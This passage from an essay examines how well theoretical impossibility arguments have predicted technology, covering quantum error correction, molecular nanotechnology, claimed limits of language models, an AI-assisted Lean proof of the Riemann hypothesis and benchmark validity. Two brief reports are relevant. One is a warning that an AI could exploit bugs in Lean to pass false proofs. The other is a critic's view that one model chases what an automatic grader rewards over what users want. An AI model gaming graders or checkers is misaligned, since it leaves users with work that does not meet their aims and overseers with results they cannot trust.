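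This is strong evidence against the view that error correction is physically impossible. It does not quite refute Kalai, who remained sceptical and whose prediction concerns much bigger machines. Google's tests of a simpler code also gave the sceptics a little support. About once an hour, a burst of errors struck many qubits together, and these bursts kept the error rate from falling below around one in ten billion cycles, even when qubits were added.

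Useful machines are still some way off. In November 2025 Quantinuum launched a 98-qubit computer and ran 48 error-corrected logical qubits on it. The same year, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take just under a million physical qubits running for less than a week. As of late 2026 nobody has built a machine close to that size. The theorists of the 1990s were right about what would happen below the threshold, but their theorems did not cover the decades it would take to get there.

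### Drexler, Smalley and the missing nanofactory

Nobody has proved a comparable theorem about Drexler's nanofactory. Its best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents their letters to each other. Smalley had argued that a machine building things atom by atom would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

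Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the other atoms would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. He compared this to the way enzymes work. Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from, and argued that they work only in water, where nobody could make steel or silicon. His claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents with almost no water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning arms working in a dry environment.

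Smalley's better objection was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but most of the time not the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler answered that one could choose other conditions or another product, and he pointed to his book's calculations that well-chosen reactions would hardly ever fail. A short list might be enough to support a claim that a factory is possible, if it includes the reactions the factory needs. In 2003 nobody had done the experiments that would show how long the list was. Smalley went too far, though, when he took Drexler's lack of a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea couldn't work, since Szilard didn't have a working strategy in 1935 either.

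The physicist Richard Jones argued more carefully in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no violations of physical law, and he agreed that living cells prove molecular machines are possible. But cells are soft and wet, and work on quite different principles from scaled-down gears. Jones thought that strong forces between surfaces and the constant jostling of molecules would cause more trouble than Drexler's supporters expected, especially at room temperature. Many components in the book were still "black boxes", and nobody knew how to get from soft machines to hard ones. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology said at the time that a fabricator within a decade was plausible. Jones called that highly implausible, and more than two decades later it is clear that he was right about the timescale.

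Experimenters have made some progress with single atoms. Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) begins with Don Eigler, who used a scanning microscope at IBM in 1990 to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials on a nickel surface four degrees above absolute zero. In 2003 a Japanese team pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, using only the mechanical force of a microscope's tip. Rintamaki considers this one of the field's most important results, because it showed that mechanical force can make and break chemical bonds at a chosen place. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with such microscopes, judged progress more strictly, pointing out in the discussion under Jones's post that nobody had demonstrated any of the reaction steps described in *Nanosystems*. In 2008 theorists published a set of molecular tools for building diamond, but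 as of 2024 no published experiment had directly followed it up.

Rintamaki lists five milestones: placing atoms mechanically at all, building a three-dimensional structure that way, then a motor, an assembler, and an object big enough to see. Researchers had reached only the first. The distance to the last is enormous. According to *Nanosystems*, a factory could assemble a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds, with each device performing at least a million operations a second. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if every operation adds one atom, the factory needs

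5 × 10²⁵ / (10⁶ × 10⁴) = 5 × 10¹⁵

devices working at once. A single microscope placing one atom a second would take about 10¹⁸ years.

Nobody has built a nanofactory in the 34 years since *Nanosystems*, but how much that counts against Drexler depends on how hard people tried. According to Rintamaki, almost all the US government's nanotechnology money went to the kind of chemistry Smalley favoured. Open Philanthropy describes a review by the National Academy of Sciences that found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rates of such factories, and recommended funding experiments. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement over feasibility was holding up the work, while Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. If nanofactories are possible but few people have worked on them, the chance of having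 none by now might have been 95 percent, compared with 100 percent if they are impossible. With those figures, the wait multiplies the odds that they are impossible by only about 1.05, though it is much stronger evidence against predictions that they would exist by 2015.

### The cases that people remember

The table sorts the cases by what theory and results suggested while people were still arguing, and shows what has happened since.

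| | Reported results in favour | No results yet, or only failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory in favour** | Quantum error correction, December 2024: works on a small scale | Powered flight, autumn 1903: flew that December. Uranium pile, 1942: worked. Quantum error correction, late 1990s: demonstrated in 2024. Nanofactory: undecided |
| **Theory against** | Radio across the Atlantic, 1901: worked. Cold fusion, 1989, and the EmDrive, 2016: did not hold up | Power from proton beams, 1933, and energy-creating motors: nobody has made one work |

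Where a case belongs depends partly on whose theory you use. Flight is in the top row because the Wrights' corrected formula was better than Newcomb's scaling argument, but this is much easier to see today than it was in 1903. Newcomb would have put flight at the bottom right, next to the energy-creating motors.

Counting these cases wouldn't show how often theory is right, because most of them became famous when somebody eminent was wrong or a spectacular claim collapsed. When an expert correctly says that a bad idea won't work, both the expert and the idea are soon forgotten.

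Retelling makes the sample of remembered predictions even less reliable. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) lists among Kelvin's mistakes an 1883 prediction that X-rays would prove to be a hoax, but Wilhelm Röntgen didn't discover X-rays until 1895. Kelvin doubted the first reports but changed his mind within weeks, after reading Röntgen's paper. The list also includes a statement from 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover, though there is no evidence that he ever said it. Another entry is a prediction that radio had no future. Yet The Spectator (1902) reported that he believed wireless telegraphy across the oceans would soon succeed, and New Zealand Herald's *Cables and Wireless Telegraphy* (1902) reported that he thought a link of about 1,000 miles across the Pacific practicable. These forecasts were easier to make after Marconi's first signals, but they were correct,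 and lists of Kelvin's predictions seldom include them.

Selective memory can badly distort a record. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 inventions and are wrong about 20 of them. If people remember half of the mistakes and 1 percent of the correct dismissals, they will remember about 10 of each. The experts' error rate will then appear to be 50 percent instead of 2 percent.

Supporters of a new technology choose their precedents in a similar way. *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004) notes that nanotechnologists refer to the past and the future much more than most scientists do. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler added the chain reaction calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project to his usual example of spaceflight, and Rintamaki mentions Charles Babbage's computers. All of these technologies began on paper and eventually worked, so they can't show how many designs that looked just as sound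 never worked.

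## Claimed theoretical limits of AI, and what AI systems then did

Simon Newcomb used correct geometry to argue against heavier-than-air flight, but people later built working aeroplanes. Since about 2023, researchers have made several similar arguments about the limits of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the mathematics is sound, but people disagree about whether it describes the systems that companies build.

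### A one percent chance of going wrong

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Yann LeCun, who had argued in the alchemy dispute that working devices usually come before their theory, thinks theory condemns this way of writing. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

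(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of making an answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun concluded that models that generate answers token by token are doomed without a major redesign. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

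Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The second assumption matters more. If a model writes a wrong line of algebra, notices the mistake and does the line again, its final answer can still be right. Even a crude method of correction makes a great difference. Suppose that a task has 1,000 steps, and that the model tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of the three attempts are wrong, which has a chance of

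3e² − 2e³ ≈ 0.0003

when e is 1 percent. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.004 percent to 74 percent. With five attempts at each step, it is 99 percent. This works only if the attempts fail independently, so the assumption that LeCun used to make errors accumulate also makes them easy to outvote. If the model has learned a false fact, all five attempts may repeat it.

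Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that LeCun was also wrong to give every token the same error rate. A few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a "not", decide whether an answer is right, and the rest are mostly grammar and repetition. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e₁ is the error rate for key tokens and e₂ is the much lower rate for the others. With 20 key tokens in 1,000, an e₁ of 1 percent and an e₂ of 0.001 percent, the answer is correct 81 percent of the time.

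The choice of 20 makes this look better than the evidence supports. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text are key. If that share stays the same as answers get longer, a 1,000-token answer is correct 40 percent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01 percent. Accuracy then falls more slowly than in LeCun's argument, but still exponentially. They suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, but acknowledge they have not fitted their model to data.

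Dependence between errors can also raise the error rate, because a model's earlier mistakes become part of its input as it continues. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which each step's error rate is slightly higher than the last. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 1 percent of itself at every step, it reaches about 0.7 percent by step 200. To refute LeCun, critics therefore have to show that something finds and fixes the mistakes, not just that errors are not independent.

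### Five cups and a list of swaps

Other limits come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same however long the problem is.

Someone with five numbered cups and a long list of swaps, such as "exchange the second and fourth cups", can find the final order by making the swaps one by one. A team could work faster by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the list.

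In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Most complexity theorists believe the cup problem can't be. If they are right, any such transformer that has to answer in a single pass will fail on a long enough list, however well its developers train it.

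Before answering, a language model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, read what it has written, and apply the next swap. Each pass then has little to do, and 1,000 written lines supply the 1,000 steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial of the problem's length (its square or cube, for instance). They showed only that a suitable transformer exists, and training may not find it. But in experiments by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, small transformers learned problems like the cup problem when they wrote out the steps and mostly failed when they didn't.

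A related theorem, from a paper by Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, attracted more publicity. Web Directions' essay *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* describes the paper. For a prompt of N tokens, a model of width d does roughly N² × d operations to produce a token. If N is 100,000 and d is 10,000, that is 10¹⁴ operations. A task that takes N³ operations would require 10¹⁵, so the model can't do it in one pass.

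The press reported that AI agents had a "math ceiling". Web Directions objects that an agent can write and run a program, and the computer then does the extra operations. The Sikkas accepted that several models together, or models combined with rigorous tools, could do more. They are partly responsible for the headlines, though, because their theorem as worded covers any "LLM-based agent" as well as the model alone.

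### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper reports an experiment and contains no impossibility theorem, but many people read it as proof that AI models can't reason. The researchers gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and to similar models that answer directly. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

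On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out fewer steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers suggested that current methods might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

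The table shows two simpler reasons why models might fail as the stack grows. It assumes that a model gets each move wrong 0.5 percent of the time, never corrects a mistake, and uses about 10 tokens to write a move.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 10,230 |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically zero | 81,910 |
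| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically zero | 10.5 million |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a constant error rate per move is enough to reduce the score from 86 percent with 5 disks to almost zero with 10. With 13 or more disks, the full list of moves would not fit within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens.

Alex Lawsen made the point about length in a reply he wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. He later acknowledged that the reply contained mistakes. In it, he also noted that Apple had scored models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, they wrote it correctly.

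These objections explain the scores of zero on the largest puzzles, but the models had started to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, well within the token limit. One model could write 31 correct moves for that puzzle but fail a river crossing that needed only 11. Apple had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it had much weaker evidence that the weakness was a fundamental barrier.

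In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system built from a small, cheap language model had solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They gave the model the rule for choosing a move and asked for one move at a time. For each move, the system took several answers, threw out badly formatted ones, and accepted a move once it was far enough ahead in the vote. This tested whether the system could carry out a procedure, not whether it could discover one. But according to LeCun's formula, a language model can't carry out a long procedure, and the system did so by adding voting, without any redesign of the model.

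### A theorem about learning any pattern

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in *Computational Brain & Behavior* to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no method is practical except for very small cases.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program of limited length that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than guessing would. They argued that the real problem must be at least as hard, because real engineers work under worse conditions.

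The proof is a reduction, showing that anyone who could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly could also solve another problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives a stream of inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which is true. This is hard because a short program can scramble its input so thoroughly, as encryption does, that the labels look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

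*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in one such proof. The paper presenting the proof informally describes the data as examples of human behaviour, but the proof itself allows data from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its labels. The theorem therefore shows that no method can quickly learn *every* pattern of this kind, which researchers had known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular source, with a great deal of structure. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

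Guerzhoy tested the proof on a task AI could already do. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, every line of the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to label them well in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

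Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her unlimited examples, but much harder by requiring her method to work on any source of data. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human-like intelligence is intractable, not that it is tractable. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and allow for a learning method that happens to suit human data, as some neural networks happen to suit photographs.

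One could try to repair the argument by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as encryption. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret list of random numbers. Without the list, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the result, so the example is not evidence about whether machines can match people.

### Training on one's own output

In 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London proved that a model gets steadily worse if it keeps training on text it generated while the share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero.

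A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program measures the heights of 100 people, calculates the average and the variance (a measure of spread), invents 100 people to match, and then repeats the process on the invented people. A sample's spread around its own average slightly understates the true spread, so the variance falls by an average of 1 percent per round. After 100 rounds, only 37 percent of the variance is left, and very tall and very short people have almost vanished. If 10 of the 100 people in every round were real, the variance would stay above 90 percent of its original value.

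Web Directions quotes a blog post that presented the theorem as mathematical proof that AI can't improve itself. Zenil's paper states that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". The paper excludes systems that keep receiving a signal from outside, such as a program that plays Go against itself and learns from who won, or a model whose proofs a computer checks. However, Zenil's own subtitle, *The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis*, also goes well beyond the theorem.

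*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, counts a model as hallucinating whenever it fails to reproduce the output of a computable function, and proves that every language model must do this for some function. By that definition, as Web Directions points out, a pocket calculator hallucinates too. The paper also says that its theorem doesn't apply to models that can look up facts from another source.

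### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proof is a severe test of these arguments, because one bad step can ruin a proof of any length. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous unproved statement in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it using prime numbers. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the difference never gets much bigger than the square root of the number counted up to.

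On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had checked that the Lean statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. Dozens of people had also confirmed that the code compiles without errors, and two separate tools had shown that the final theorem is exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof as well.

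Aaronson warned on the day of the release that Lean once had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1, and that an AI system could exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false theorem, which deals with most of this worry. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes further checks, run on a university's computers, that found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. He then checked a shortened version of about 76,000 lines.

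If each of the 17 million lines had an independent chance of only one in a million of containing an error that nobody corrected, the chance that they were all sound would be

(1 − 0.000001)^17,000,000 ≈ 0.00000004

or about 1 in 24 million. Claude did not need to be anywhere near that accurate, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the author can try again.

People who relied on past trends also did badly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that in July, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a resolution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Some of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day period, it estimated the chance of a proof at 0.05 percent.

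### Thirty-two problems out of a hundred

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, by AI or with its help. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, so the rate has risen at least seventyfold. This is stronger evidence than a single proof, which might have been a lucky match between a model and a problem. Mathematicians had also made these problems famous long before any AI could attempt them, so AI companies can't have chosen them for being easy for AI.

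OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in a single day that October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company's model had tried about 4,000 major open problems, so it produced a result for about 9 percent of them. It fully solved 63 percent of those, or roughly 6 percent of everything it tried. That is an impressive record on problems that had defeated specialists. The model still failed on most of them, but those failures do not show that the impossibility arguments were right.

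Leech and colleagues also report that 42 percent of the results had a complete proof in Lean. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others. By the time of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson knew of several AI results without Lean proofs that had to be retracted, but he knew of no retractions among results with Lean proofs. Evidently, AI models were still making mistakes they didn't detect, and Lean was catching them.

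### What the sceptics say now

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that took people years to write. Medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a great achievement with few other uses.

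Alpöge certainly contributed. By his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, he steered the work towards a setting where two different ideas could combine, and then Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. It's hard to tell how far Claude would have got without him, because nobody has published a test of that. OpenAI's October results suggest that AI often needs less help. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary computing on the company's professional chatbot service, and probably nobody guided 4,000 attempts as closely as Alpöge guided his. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check how much its staff contributed to the rest.

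Marcus has a better claim to foresight than most people in this debate, because he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. Yudkowsky agrees with him about the mechanism but draws the opposite conclusion about danger. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. The two disagree about how much can be tested this way. Marcus thinks of contracts and patients, where nobody has an automatic test of success, while Yudkowsky thinks of AI research, where researchers can often measure whether a new model is better.

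Others reply that AI only recombines what people already know. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and said that AI had not yet developed a substantial theory of its own. The essay said this would probably change, perhaps within months. In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the results that people had produced over the previous decade.

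The point about recombination has held up better, but it may not be much of a criticism. The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and he called the solutions "deeply creative" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Marcus says that nobody has yet drawn new techniques from the Riemann proof, but the proof was two days old when he wrote, and hardly anyone could have understood it by then.

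The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make that difficulty their main objection. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, distinguish a formal proof, which a machine can check line by line, from the kind mathematicians have nearly always written, which other people can follow and discuss. A reader who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. A reader of 17 million lines of Lean has to trust the checkers. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that no human being can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. (Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), had pointed out that the association speaks only for its members.)

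This is a serious loss, because mathematicians wanted the proof partly for what it would teach them, but it may be temporary. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, though it still assumes 13 steps without justifying them. Some of the despair over the proof's length was also misplaced. Marcus gave the length as 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and put the real one at about 60,000. Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Most mathematicians now accept that theorem, although nobody has checked all the cases by hand.

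In his reply, Marcus keeps the old claim that a language model working alone is unreliable over long stretches of exact reasoning. He gives up the claim that this prevents language models from producing such reasoning, because a model working with a checker and a good mathematician has now done it. De Toffoli and Duede don't defend any of the old claims about AI's limits. They have moved from the question of what AI can do to the question of what mathematicians should want from a proof, and they could be right about that even if AI proved every open conjecture.

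LeCun still holds his conclusion and has another argument for it. In April of that year, according to Brown University (2026), he argued for systems with a "world model", which predicts the results of an action and so can be used for planning. That argument is about acting safely in the physical world and doesn't depend on the formula for accumulating errors, so the Riemann proof hardly weakens it.

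### Correct theorems about other machines

All of these theorems still hold. A transformer that answers in one pass still has the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal described, and a model that trains only on its own output still degrades. In most cases the mistake was to apply a theorem to systems that didn't meet its conditions. LeCun's case is different because his formula was simple arithmetic, and its conclusion depended on the incorrect guess that models would not correct their errors.

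Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the theory was right and only its application was wrong. But a theory that never applies to a real machine is no use for judging one. By that standard, Merrill and Sabharwal's work did well because it explains why models need to write out their steps, although engineers had found by experiment in 2022 that this helped. Zenil's theorem identifies what a self-improving system needs from outside, and Lean supplied that to Claude. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem did badly because a result about every possible pattern gives almost no information about the patterns in human behaviour.

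These faults were detectable before the Riemann proof. Guerzhoy exposed the one in van Rooij's proof in 2024 by asking what it implied about a system that already worked. LeCun's formula fails the same check. When he presented it in 2024, models were already writing coherent answers of 2,000 tokens. To get half of such answers right without corrections, a model would need an error rate below about 0.035 percent per token. Either models were already that accurate or they were recovering from their mistakes, and in both cases his example of a 1 percent error rate was the wrong one to use.

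Marcus's present claim is easier to test fairly than LeCun's, because he names the condition that matters. If he is right, AI should advance much more slowly wherever checking an answer is slow or expensive. A sceptic and an optimist could take the same list of well-known problems in medicine or law and each predict how many AI will solve by a given year. They would need to agree beforehand on who decides whether a problem has been solved, which is much harder without something like Lean.

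## What test results show about an AI system's abilities

Hardly anyone wants the answers to a benchmark for their own sake, the way mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A company that buys an AI model because of its score on a coding test wants the model to write the company's own code. A government that asks for a biology test wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In both cases, the score matters only as evidence about something the test didn't measure directly.

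In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about the "construct validity" of tests. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. If a school tests arithmetic with long word problems, for example, a pupil who adds well but reads badly will get a low score, and another who has seen last year's paper may get a high one. To interpret the scores, a teacher needs a theory, however simple, of how pupils arrive at their answers.

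### The theory inside a benchmark

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that every AI benchmark contains a theory of the ability it measures, and that researchers rarely examine that theory. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Kalaitzidis thinks a worse problem can arise in AI, where researchers keep the systems that score well and then redefine the ability as whatever the test can detect, so nobody notices what is missing.

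The choice of which subjects to test also depends on a theory about where AI will matter. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They left out government and real estate because they expect advanced AI to matter most in a few fields, and they think other benchmarks were wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. Both ways of choosing fields are defensible, but they can put different systems in first place. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on this benchmark although it was weak at software engineering.

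One of the 11 fields is alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent there, about four times the previous best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the benchmark's publisher as saying that much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz doesn't dispute the results, but he disagrees with the publisher about what "alignment" covers. He considers the same model "pretty misaligned" because it tends to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward instead of what the user wanted.

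Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step remedy. The designer of a test states the claimed ability, identifies the theory of what that ability requires, works out what a system would need in order to have it, and checks whether the test could distinguish such a system from one that gets the same score some other way.

The paper applies this to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI systems that would keep learning on their own after release. They would judge such a system by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and by how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both measures record only the result. A system might match the human figures because of its earlier training, without learning anything from the effects of its own actions. A better test would be to cut off the feedback partway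 through and check whether the system stops improving.

That is a good experiment, and an engineer could use it without accepting the rest of the argument. The remedy is less convincing as a general rule, because it requires a test to identify the mechanism that produces an answer. An employer doesn't usually care about the mechanism if the work is good. Kalaitzidis replies that a system relying on a substitute will fail in conditions unlike the test, which is a claim about outcomes. The paper says it would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed by the four steps. The paper offers one worked audit but no such comparison, so the method is still unproven by its own standard.

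People may also disagree at the second step. Kalaitzidis derives requirements from several schools of psychology but acknowledges that, according to some of them, competence can't be separated from the setting where a person shows it. No general test of ability could satisfy those schools. Kalaitzidis treats such disagreements as findings, but a company that needs a test this month would still have to decide which theory to base it on.

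### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

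ARC Prize tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A person playing under the standard setup would forget her reasoning after every turn and have to rely on her notes.

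| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All eight scores belong to the same model. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 percent in its opening paragraph. The technology site The Next Web took the opposite view in its headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The headline goes too far, because a harness can't play the games by itself, and the standard score depends on a harness too.

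Which score to use depends on the claim. The adapted score suits someone who plans to run the model with its reasoning preserved, while someone comparing companies under equal conditions needs the standard score. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports standard scores of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two setups also come close to the experiment that Kalaitzidis recommends. At maximum effort, removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered its score from 98.6 to 62.7 percent. Much of its success therefore depended on building on what it had already worked out. ARC Prize also found that the model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and finished 96 percent of the levels in fewer actions than the median person. This makes it unlikely that the model was finding solutions by trial and error.

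The result doesn't show that the model would do as well at anything other than small games with definite rules. ARC Prize wants to track progress towards AI that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and saying that a model can do this is a far larger claim. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and said the key question was how robust the ability was. He also predicted that people would find "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

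### A tie on the index

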